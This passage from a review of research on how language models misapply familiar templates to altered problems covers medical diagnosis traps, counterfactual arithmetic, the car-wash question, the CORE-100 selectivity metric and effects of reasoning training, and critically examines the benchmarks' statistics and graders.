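| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% | 28% |

Choosing at random between the two leading diagnoses in every case would produce a trap rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's, so the trap rate alone does not show that a model favors the old diagnosis. But random choice would also give the new diagnosis half the time, whereas GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis nearly twice as often as it switched, and Gemini kept it three times as often. Both models clearly gave the changed detail too little weight.

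The three models that checked the altered medical cases, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also took the test. They could often recognise that a case fitted the new diagnosis when someone proposed it, but they rarely reached that diagnosis themselves. This counts against the medical version of the difficulty objection, which is that a model may lack the knowledge to work out what the changed detail implies.

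A more serious problem is that the old diagnosis may not be wrong. A man who has had a blood clot can still have a collapsed lung, and this one is a young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs. A doctor would consider both possibilities and order a scan. The test requires a single answer, so a model that ranks the embolism a close second scores the same as one that never considered it. Many of the "wrong" diagnoses in *MedEinst* may only be less likely than the official ones, unlike the answer 1/12 to the altered round-table problem, which is false.

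Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the errors of three models by cause, and people checked some of the results. In about 35% of GPT-5's own errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. In 43% it mentioned the detail but did not analyse it enough, and in 22% it explained the detail away to keep its first diagnosis. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the remaining errors, but they are presumably shares of all errors, since the three figures add up to 100%.) Overlooking a detail and explaining it away need different remedies. Explaining it away resembles the fault that Jang and colleagues found in reasoning models that override stated conditions.

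The researchers also claim that larger models are no more resistant to the trap, and that greater ability may even make it worse because strong expectations hide contrary evidence. In the three Qwen3 models, which offer the cleanest comparison of size, the trap rate fell by about 11 points between 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, then hardly changed at 235 billion. Chen and colleagues cite GPT-5 and Gemini as evidence that scale makes the problem worse, but the sizes of those models are not public. Training on medicine does not reliably prevent the error either. The medical model Baichuan-M2-32B had the highest trap rate, at 66.1%. The results support the claim that a larger model is not necessarily safer, but they do not show that size makes the problem worse.

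*MedEinst* describes itself as the first benchmark for this effect in medical models, but it was not the first study of it. A 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* by Jonathan Kim and others, which Chen and colleagues cite, attributed failures in clinical problem-solving to inflexible reasoning. The altered surgeon riddle also comes from a study of medical reasoning, though the riddle doesn't test medical knowledge.

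### A system that checks the evidence

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called ECR-Agent, a system that makes a model follow a fixed procedure before it settles on a diagnosis. It works in four steps:

1. The model names five likely diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's symptoms and history without reference to any diagnosis, and marks each item as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. It searches medical databases for evidence that would distinguish between the candidates, and records what matches or contradicts the patient's case.
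3. For each candidate, it asks what else the disease should have caused. It rereads the case for anything missing and counts what it cannot find against that diagnosis.
4. It scores each candidate by adding up the matches and subtracting the contradictions and missing findings, with a weight for each. It then considers the scores alongside similar solved cases and gives a final answer.

Two existing systems, in which several copies of a model discuss a case, lowered Qwen3-32B's trap rate only slightly, from 43.5% for the model alone to 40.3% and 41.7%, and they diagnosed far fewer of the original cases correctly. Chen and colleagues say that such discussion amplifies the bias, but these trap rates do not support that claim.

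ECR-Agent, which uses the same model, did much better on the original cases and somewhat better on the altered ones.

| System | Original case right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate | Altered case right, given that the original was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| With the checking procedure | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% | 36% |
| With the procedure and experience from solved cases | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 35% |

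The comparison with other systems is uneven because ECR-Agent had already worked through 853 cases from the same collection, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, while the other systems had no examples. The second row of the table is a fairer measure of the checks, which reduced the trap rate by about 5 points, although they also draw on outside databases.

The system also reached some right answers for poor reasons. In the case of the man with chest pain, it correctly switched from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to pulmonary embolism. But in its record, it treated the earlier blood clot as ruling out pneumothorax, which a clot does not do. It also counted the lack of a scan showing pneumothorax against that diagnosis, even though the case description includes no scans.

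Practice on solved cases raised accuracy on the original cases by another 14 points and lowered the trap rate further. But among the pairs where the system got the original case right, its accuracy on the altered case did not improve, because it repeated the old diagnosis less often but gave another wrong one more often.

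## How to tell whether a model checked that the familiar method fits

A right answer does not show that a model checked its method. Suppose a test contains only problems on which the usual answer is wrong. A model that reads each problem carefully will do well, but so will one that has learned to avoid the usual answer whenever a problem looks familiar. The second model would fail on the ordinary problems that this test leaves out.

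Researchers change a problem and see how the model's answers change. The best-known early test changed details that don't affect which method is right, and critics have since found simpler explanations for many of its results.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated 50 versions of each of 100 school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

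*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, compared each model's drop with what chance alone would produce. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The post also gives evidence that the new versions contain larger numbers. For example, one original question involves 62 toys, and its new versions involve 100 to 500. Small models make more mistakes with longer numbers even when they have set up the right calculation.

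Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers had grown. They reran 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Eight models' scores changed significantly, but four of these changes were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the larger numbers. Microsoft's small Phi-2 no longer did significantly worse when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably found the right steps all along.

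A model's accuracy can depend on the numbers in a problem even when they are all small. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a question with no number above seven. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 was nearly always right with one choice of numbers and almost never right with another. The researchers also asked how many girls there are in total, which is again *M* + 1, and the models got this right whatever the numbers were, so adding one was not the difficulty. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the original question, but their scores still varied widely with the numbers.

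This is good evidence that irrelevant features affected the answers of those models. It doesn't show whether a model checks that its method fits, because new numbers are a simple alteration that leaves the usual method valid. A model that never checks can still answer correctly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added details that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered every model's accuracy, in one case by more than 65%, and an analysis in ICLR Blogposts found the drop significant for all of them.

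The weakness of this test is its questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then picked out the 117 questions in which the added detail could not reasonably affect the answer. Accuracy on those fell by at most 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may well want them left out, so many of the supposed errors were reasonable readings of an unclear question.

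The GPT-4o version was the same one Apple had tested, so progress since 2024 cannot be the whole explanation. However, the filter may have removed the most tempting details along with the unfair ones. The filtering also depended on judgement. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept 36%.

### New rules

Changing a rule is a better test, because the usual procedure then gives a wrong answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept each task the same but changed the background conditions. In one of their 11 tasks, models had to add in base 9, which has no digit above 8. To add 45 and 36, a solver adds 5 and 6 to get one nine and two left over, writes 2 and carries 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the sum is 82. A model that falls back on base-10 addition will answer 81.

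A model might also give the wrong answer because it did not understand the rule. Wu and colleagues therefore asked a much simpler question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). A model that gets this right but still adds in base 10 understood the rule but did not apply it.

GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but much worse than on the ordinary ones. In the altered chess task, the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked them whether an opening was legal. The models did no better than guessing, according to MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024).

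It is hard to know how large a drop is reasonable. MIT's article says that human players "are expected to" cope with the altered chess positions if they have enough time, but this is an expectation and not a measurement. Most people would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too. A similar dispute arose over analogy problems based on the alphabet, after critics shuffled the order of the letters and reported that models failed. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied with evidence that models could solve the shuffled versions as well. (Holyoak had run the fortress experiments with Gick more than 40 years earlier.)

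A better test would change a single fact, leave both versions equally easy and compare the models with people who answered the same questions.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading models that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. On the first try, 42 recommended walking, and only 5 answered correctly ten times out of ten.

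Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this question the starting point for a much larger study, *The Model Says Walk*. The template, that people walk short distances, assumes the traveller has nothing large to bring. The altered surgeon riddle states the fact that rules out the usual answer, but here the reader has to supply it from general knowledge. Models surely know that a car wash needs a car. They averaged 40% on the brainteasers in *BrainBench* (2026) that have hidden physical conditions like this one, and that paper also attributes the failure to models not using knowledge they have.

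A model that always recommended driving would pass the car-wash question, and any single question has this kind of weakness. Li and colleagues therefore wrote matched pairs of questions. In the second version, the person only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is the sensible choice.

Their main test, CORE-100, contains 100 everyday scenarios in four versions each:

- In the "active" version, a hidden condition rules out the tempting option.
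- In the "removed" version, the condition no longer applies.
- In the "explicit" version, the text states the condition.
- A control version adds a clause that draws attention without stating the condition.

Ten models answered each of the 400 prompts seven times in July 2026. They had to choose between two options, so a simple program could score nearly all the answers.

### A score for selectivity

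In each scenario, the hidden condition calls for one of the two options, such as driving to the car wash. Let *p*_A be the share of answers that choose this option in the active version, and *p*_R the share that choose the same option in the removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

A model whose answer always follows the condition has *S* = 1. A model that always recommends driving has *p*_A = *p*_R = 1, so *S* = 0. A model that always recommends walking also has *S* = 0.

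Accuracy is *p*_A on the active version and 1 − *p*_R on the removed version. The average of the two is the balanced accuracy:

(*p*_A + 1 − *p*_R)/2 = (1 + *S*)/2

The model that always recommends driving gets 100% on the active version but has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Subtracting balanced accuracy from *p*_A shows how much a test made up only of active versions would overstate a model's ability:

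*p*_A − (1 + *S*)/2 = ½[*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A)]

Here *p*_R is the over-activation rate, or how often the model acts on a condition that does not apply. The under-activation rate, 1 − *p*_A, is how often it misses a condition that does apply. The overstatement is therefore half the amount by which the over-activation rate exceeds the under-activation rate. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is ½(18.4 − 0) = 9.2 percentage points, and for GPT-5.4 it is ½(30.6 − 8.4) = 11.1 percentage points.

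| | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | 93% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 91% | 9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 | 81% | 11 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 gets a perfect score on the active versions alone, higher than the human raters. When both versions are counted, it scores slightly below the raters and drops from first to fourth among the ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes first, with a selectivity of 0.88, about the same as the raters'.

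The counts by scenario separate the two kinds of error. GPT-5.4's most common answer changed as it should between the two versions in 63 of the 100 scenarios. In 29, its most common answer in both versions was the option that the condition requires, and in 8 it was the tempting option. For Claude Opus 4.6, the counts are 81, 19 and 0.

The human figures somewhat overstate human performance because they come from 22 trained raters, whose ratings Li and colleagues also used to decide which scenarios to keep. Only 54 of the first 100 scenarios passed, and the researchers repaired or rewrote the others over two more rounds. This high failure rate among carefully written questions suggests that tests without this kind of check contain many unclear ones.

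Selectivity also gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. Walking to the car wash is a mistaken substitution that leaves the car unwashed, while driving 100 metres for a gift card only wastes some petrol. *p*_A is more useful for predicting harm, and *S* is better evidence of whether the answer depends on the condition. Even a high *S* doesn't prove that a model reasoned about the condition, since it might have learned to associate the words "gift card" with walking.

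### Moving the car wash further away

Another way to find out what controls an answer is to vary one feature over a wide range. Li and colleagues did this with distance, using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With these, researchers can calculate the probability of each answer instead of collecting many replies. The test has three steps:

1. For each prompt, calculate the score ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive). A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2, for example, means that walking is about nine times as probable as driving.
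2. Ask the car-wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, with five wordings at each distance.
3. Do the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense nearby and driving makes sense far away.

If the need to bring the car determined the model's answer, the car-wash curve would be flat and below zero, because walking is wrong at every distance. The coffee-shop curve would start above zero and fall below it as the distance grew.

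In the first version of the study, all six models instead produced S-shaped curves for the car wash that fell with distance, as the curves for the coffee shop did. The models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres. Beyond that point they all answered the car-wash question correctly, but only because the trip was long. They would have scored full marks on a test that asked only about a car wash 5 kilometres away.

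A model could also get the original question right because it tends to recommend driving in general. Its car-wash curve would then be flat and correct, but its coffee-shop curve would be flat too. Recommending driving to a car wash 50 metres away is therefore evidence of a check only if the same model recommends walking to a coffee shop at that distance.

On average, the models' car-wash curves lay between 1.9 and 13.4 units below their coffee-shop curves, so the purpose of the trip had some effect on their answers. Li and colleagues' description of the distance rule as "approximately context-independent" is therefore a little too strong. Even Qwen3.5-27B, which had the largest shift, recommended walking when the car wash was 10 metres away. The models seem to have treated the need for the car as one reason to drive and weighed it against the short distance, but washing the car requires taking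 it there, whatever the distance.

The researchers also replaced parts of the question one at a time. Contradicting the distance moved the score 9 to 38 times as far as contradicting the purpose. The curves are better evidence than these ratios, which are unstable because the denominator, the effect of the purpose, was close to zero for several models.

The same models passed some tests of this type. On a question about moving a sofa, even Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the six, favored the correct answer at every distance. But it recommended that one person carry a 500-pound safe upstairs, however long the alternative took, while larger Qwen models got this right.

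### The conditions that models miss

CORE-100 covers five types of condition. The table gives the averages over the ten models.

| Type of condition | Example | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 72.9% | 18.8% | 0.54 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa on foot | 92.3% | 20.6% | 0.72 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 99.5% | 21.5% | 0.78 |
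| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 99.6% | 21.4% | 0.78 |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 99.7% | 28.0% | 0.72 |

Almost all of the missed conditions were of the first two types. GPT-5.4 chose the right option in 47% of its answers to active presence scenarios and 100% of its answers to the other four types, so all of its under-activation came from missing the requirement that something be present. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the active presence scenarios. Although there were only 16 of these scenarios and the researchers describe the breakdown as exploratory, the gap is large.

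Presence was also the hardest type in an earlier test by the same team, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and it is the only type whose result held up in both tests. Procedure was second hardest in HOB, but models almost never missed a procedural condition in CORE-100.

Over-activation was spread more evenly across the types of condition. For every type, the models chose the more demanding option in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the cases where nothing required it. A general preference for the safer-looking option would explain this better than trouble with any particular type of condition.

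### Prompts that seem to help

The models already contain the knowledge that a car wash needs a car, so a suitable prompt might get them to use it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested a prompt called STAR, which makes a model write down the situation and the task before it answers. With this prompt, the model got the car-wash question right in 17 of 20 attempts. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as getting the person there in the other 3.

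*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts with the STAR prompt alone. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The scoring checked only whether the model answered "drive", so it cannot show whether STAR made the model check the condition or just made that answer more likely.

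Paired scoring can separate the two. Li and colleagues tested three general instructions on four models, for twelve comparisons. These told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. They separately tested a fourth, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable.

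Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a reliable gain in selectivity. DeepSeek-R1 improved by about 4 points when told to break the goal down. With twelve comparisons, one is quite likely to look significant by luck, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. The smallest *p*-value (the chance of a result at least this large if the instruction had no effect) had to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.0032. The next smallest, from a model that had got worse, was 0.0102, which missed its threshold of 0.05/11, or about 0.0045.

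| Model and instruction | Change in *p*_A | Change in *p*_R | Change in *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, break the goal down | +3.3 points | −0.9 | +4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, break the goal down | −5.4 | +0.2 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.4, list the conditions | +0.4 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, imagine the resource unavailable | −0.3 | +30.8 | −31.1 |

The last row shows why the removed versions matter. The instruction made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1 on the active versions, but on the removed versions it led the model to choose the more demanding option about 31 points more often. A test without pairs would have missed this effect.

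The results do not show that prompting is useless, because Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on the active versions and the researchers tried only one wording of each instruction. Stating the condition outright helped the weaker models a good deal. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80.4% on the active versions to 96.7% on the explicit ones. The control clause, which drew attention without stating the condition, changed no model's accuracy by more than about 2 points. The weaker models were missing the condition itself, and telling them to think harder rarely led them to find it.

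### A faulty grader and a revised paper

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* used HOB, a set of 500 questions. Fourteen models answered each question ten times in their own words, and a question counted as solved only if all ten answers were right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 74.6%. On the matched pairs, 12 of the 14 models did worse when the researchers removed the hidden condition, and the average fell from 69.2% to 50.9%. Li and colleagues concluded that many correct answers reflected a habit of choosing the harder option.

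Qwen3-32B, one of the fourteen, also graded all the answers, including its own. The first version reported almost perfect agreement between this grader and human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the revised version, two people checked 300 answers without seeing the grades, and kappa was 0.79. The new sample included many wrong and ambiguous answers by design, which would lower agreement with any grader. But agreement was worst on the questions without a hidden condition, and the drop from 69.2% to 50.9% depends on the grades for those questions. One of the two annotators agreed with the grader on them only 74.7% of the time.

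In a second check, GPT-5.4 graded 480 answers from CORE-100 that the scoring program had already classified. Its instructions described each scenario's hidden condition, even for the removed versions, where the condition no longer applied. It agreed with the program on all 360 answers to the other versions but on only 25 of the 120 answers to the removed ones. With neutral instructions, it agreed on all 480. A grader's instructions can clearly make models appear biased, although HOB's grader had received a note that the condition was gone, so its errors were probably less severe.

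The revised version puts more weight on CORE-100, where the models choose between two fixed options and no model has to interpret the answers. The researchers also set their analysis plan in advance and later logged five amendments to it. Over-activation was milder after these changes but still present. On the removed versions, models chose the more demanding option 22% of the time, compared with 10% for the human raters.

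The claim about prompting has less support. In the first version, telling models to list the necessary conditions before answering, which the researchers called goal decomposition, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on HOB by 6.3 points and Llama 4 Scout's by 9.0. That score combined questions with and without a hidden condition, so it did not show whether the models had become more selective. In CORE-100, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 4.4 points, though the drop did not meet the stricter significance threshold for twelve comparisons.

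### Recall, written reasoning and human answers

Recall tests, like the one that had models complete the openings of riddles, can show that a model has seen a problem before, but not that it used what it remembered. They are also of little use when the template is a general habit, such as "walk if it's close," that is familiar from many ordinary conversations rather than from a particular text. Li and colleagues found none of HOB's basic scenarios word for word in two large public collections of web text, yet models still got many of them wrong.

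A chain of thought may name the method and the condition, but it need not report how the model reached its answer. With one of the longer prompts tested in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, 7 of 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those 7 recommended driving. Four other answers recommended driving without mentioning the condition. A program counted the mentions by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed some, but some answers evidently included the condition without basing the recommendation on it. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar evidence by asking models opposite questions. A model that gives plausible reasons for two contradictory answers cannot have been guided by the facts in both cases.

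Written reasoning is most convincing when the answer confirms it. When o1-mini wrote that it had to subtract the five small kiwis and then answered 185, the answer matched the mistake, and it is hard to see how else the model would have reached that number. A correct explanation followed by a correct answer is weaker evidence, because the model could have produced the same answer without the explanation.

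The STAR results are suggestive but fall between these cases. The task line predicted the answer in all 20 attempts. The line may have influenced the answer, or the model may already have been likely to give that answer when it wrote the line. Researchers could test this by writing the task line themselves, in both forms, and comparing the answers. This would show whether the line affects the answer, but they would need to look inside the model to find out what else does.

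Human answers can show that a question is clear and that its official answer is the one most people would give, a check the kiwi questions badly needed. They also set a realistic standard, since even the raters in CORE-100 were not perfectly selective. But comparing a model's habit with people's is fair only if the people have that habit too. The people in the riddle experiment did not. The car-wash question is a fairer comparison because nearly everyone has learned to walk short distances.

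## What makes the mistake more or less likely

If a template's frequency in training text makes models more likely to apply it, they should do worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones, even when both are equally simple. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023).

### How common the familiar version is

One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. Both models decoded messages with a shift of 13 much better than those with a shift of 2. When GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, which is also rare, it decoded the sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

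GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was more probable text. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words.

These results show that rare tasks are harder for the models, but they don't by themselves show that common tasks mislead them. In another task, GPT-4 had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, and it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The familiar formula, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. It would have given 622.4, so GPT-4 had made an error in the unfamiliar calculation rather than used the familiar formula.

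A year later, the same team tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model handled rare versions of tasks far better than earlier models did. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but used many more tokens for the second letters. On harder material, the gap in accuracy between common and rare versions returned. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

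Newer evidence is mixed. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published single-solution logic puzzles until several solutions were valid, including the original. It then compared how often three models gave the original solution with a forecast based on a mixture of solving procedures. The models showed no clear preference for the original: their rates differed from the forecast by +0.5, −0.1 and +0.6 percentage points, with margins of error of 5 or 6 points. Nobody knows whether the models had seen these puzzles in training, so the result may not apply to famous puzzles.

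*Formula-One Prompting* (2026) reports that in one large training collection, phrases typical of solving a problem with equations are 121 times as common as phrases typical of solving it with a program. This fits the paper's finding that asking for equations first works well on applied mathematics. But the paper acknowledges that this is only a correlation, and the two methods differ in many other ways. *The Riddle Riddle* links remembering a riddle to failing its altered version, which is more direct evidence that familiarity can mislead.

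### When the familiar version is the better bet

McCoy and colleagues' explanation for the effect of the answer's probability starts from Bayes's theorem:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

Only one message fits the input in a cipher, so how common that message is should make no difference. But a model that is slightly unsure which message fits will lean toward those that are more common in general. The researchers claim only that training on prediction should make a model behave roughly as if it weighed the messages this way, not that it carries out the calculation.

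The same reasoning can make it look sensible to ignore a changed detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives the surgeon riddle with the altered wording. The writer may have meant the alteration, or may have meant the classic riddle and made a slip. The classic is 200 times as common as the altered riddle. The changed wording is 50 times as likely if the writer meant the alteration as it is if they slipped. The odds that the writer meant the classic are then

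200 × 1/50 = 4 to 1

A model that answers "the mother" would be giving the writer the answer they wanted 80% of the time.

This is still a poor policy when the text is clear. The figure of 200 describes training text, but the relevant ratio is the one among questions people ask the model. Someone who already knows the classic riddle has little reason to ask for its answer, so altered versions are probably much more common among real questions than on the web. If the ratio among real questions were 20 instead of 200, the odds would be 5 to 2 in favour of the alteration.

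The figure of 50 is also too low for most clear alterations. A slip can change one word, but it rarely produces two changes that fit together. If each of two such changes is independently 50 times as likely under a real alteration as under a slip, the pair is 2,500 times as likely. The classic is still 200 times as common, so the odds are 12.5 to 1 in favour of the alteration. A sentence that explicitly rules out the familiar reading is even less likely to be a slip.

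### Training a model to reason

Some reasoning models override even statements that rule out the familiar problem. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang and colleagues describe a puzzle that states "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". A model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. In another puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile, which let it use the Fibonacci sequence, the usual solution to a famous problem about breeding rabbits.

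Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 items. To write the mathematical ones, a language model proposed five changes to each of 90 AIME problems and 130 hard problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH. After another model and a person had rejected the unsuitable ones, 34 and 50 were left. The other 80 items are altered versions of ten classic puzzles. Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models override a condition:

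- In *interpretation overload*, the model keeps proposing new readings of a plain statement and drifts between them.
- In *input distrust*, it assumes that the statement contains a typing error or a mistranslation.
- In *partial instruction attention*, it follows some of the instructions, often the last or most prominent, and neglects the rest.

A model can also fail because it missed the condition, so the researchers used a language model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer reflected it. Their main score is accuracy among attempts that passed this check. Each cell below gives the score without long reasoning, then with it. The last column counts every attempt at the puzzles, including those that failed the check.

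| Models compared | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles | Altered puzzles, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off and on | 46%, 24% | 55%, 27% | 74%, 38% | 65%, 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 45%, 33% | 51%, 35% | 74%, 38% | 68%, 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 55%, 49% | 61%, 49% | 66%, 52% | 54%, 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 58%, 57% | 42%, 40% | 80%, 66% | 73%, 53% |
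| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off and on | 59%, 50% | 57%, 56% | 70%, 69% | 66%, 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 59%, 49% | 56%, 48% | 41%, 39% | 30%, 38% |

The reasoning versions have lower main scores throughout this table, but many of the gaps are small. The published margins are about 5 to 8 points on the mathematics problems, and only Qwen3-235B has a gap clearly larger than that on both sets. Gemini's puzzle scores are nearly the same with and without reasoning.

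The main score also favours the models without long reasoning, because it leaves out attempts in which they overlooked the condition. DeepSeek V3 noticed the condition in 80% of its attempts at the puzzles, compared with 97% for R1. When all attempts are counted, R1 trails V3 by 3 points instead of 14, and QwQ-32B does better than the model it was developed from. Long reasoning seems to have made some models better at noticing a condition but worse at following it. Both measures show large losses for both Qwen3 models and for Claude on the puzzles.

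The researchers also measured how much of the reasoning followed the solution to the original problem. They split each answer into paragraphs and used software to compare each paragraph's meaning with written solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then it fell steeply. In reasoning models' wrong answers, this share grew as the reasoning went on.

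The 40% figure could be a sign of the mistake rather than its cause, because a model that has already settled on the old problem will keep writing paragraphs that resemble the old solution. It may still be true that a model can recover from a brief detour but not from a long one. Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short did raise its main score on the altered AIME problems from 33% to 54%, but its score on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%.

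Jang and colleagues report on their project page that models of different sizes, trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning, show the same rigidity. They do not know which part of the training causes it. Chen and colleagues also found no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to the trap in medical diagnosis.

Studies of problems with a missing fact give better evidence about training, because they compare the same model before and after training. The usual method needs the missing fact, so a model that gives a definite answer has invented a value and solved a different problem. One such problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers if the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The full version says that the list starts at 1. Without that information, many answers are possible, but a model trained in the standard way assumed that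 there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on ordinary competition problems and rewarded right answers. All four became much less likely to answer "I don't know", in some cases by more than 80%. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, found the same with newer models. Scores for handling missing facts fell from 22.8 to 8.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.2 to 5.3 for Qwen3-14B, while both models became much better at ordinary mathematics.

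Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning less specific to the problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026) followed models as they were trained this way to act in simulated environments. Their reasoning stayed fluent and varied, but it became harder to tell from the text which situation the model was reasoning about. The paper calls this template collapse. Filtering the training examples reduced it.

Other recent work is more favourable to reasoning models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found them more robust than other models on altered versions of tests about what characters in a story believe, though it attributes most of this to greater general ability. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) used 115 problems from *MATH-Perturb*. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 94% of the simple alterations and 84% of the hard ones. The paper also measured how much the mix of problem-solving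 steps differed between solutions to the original and altered problems, where 0 means an identical mix. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was 0.043 for simple alterations and 0.066 for hard ones, and the other five models showed the same pattern. The models did change their approach when the problem required it, although a different mix of steps may not be the right one.

Models sometimes treat everyday reasoning as a problem in formal logic. Logic permits the step from "the shop is open" to "the shop is open or pigs can fly", but hardly anyone would say this in conversation. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to apply the formal rules even when people find the conclusions unacceptable. Instructions could make the models reason considerably more formally, but were much less effective at making them reason as people do in everyday life.

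These findings are compatible because reasoning makes a model better able to work out an altered problem, but a model trained only on complete problems that have answers gets no practice in rejecting a method it has started to use. The choice of method can also be somewhat arbitrary. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained to imitate the reasoning of stronger ones, and found that their choice of strategy correlated with irrelevant features of the wording rather than the structure of the problem. Starting a solution with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", could change its length, structure and accuracy.

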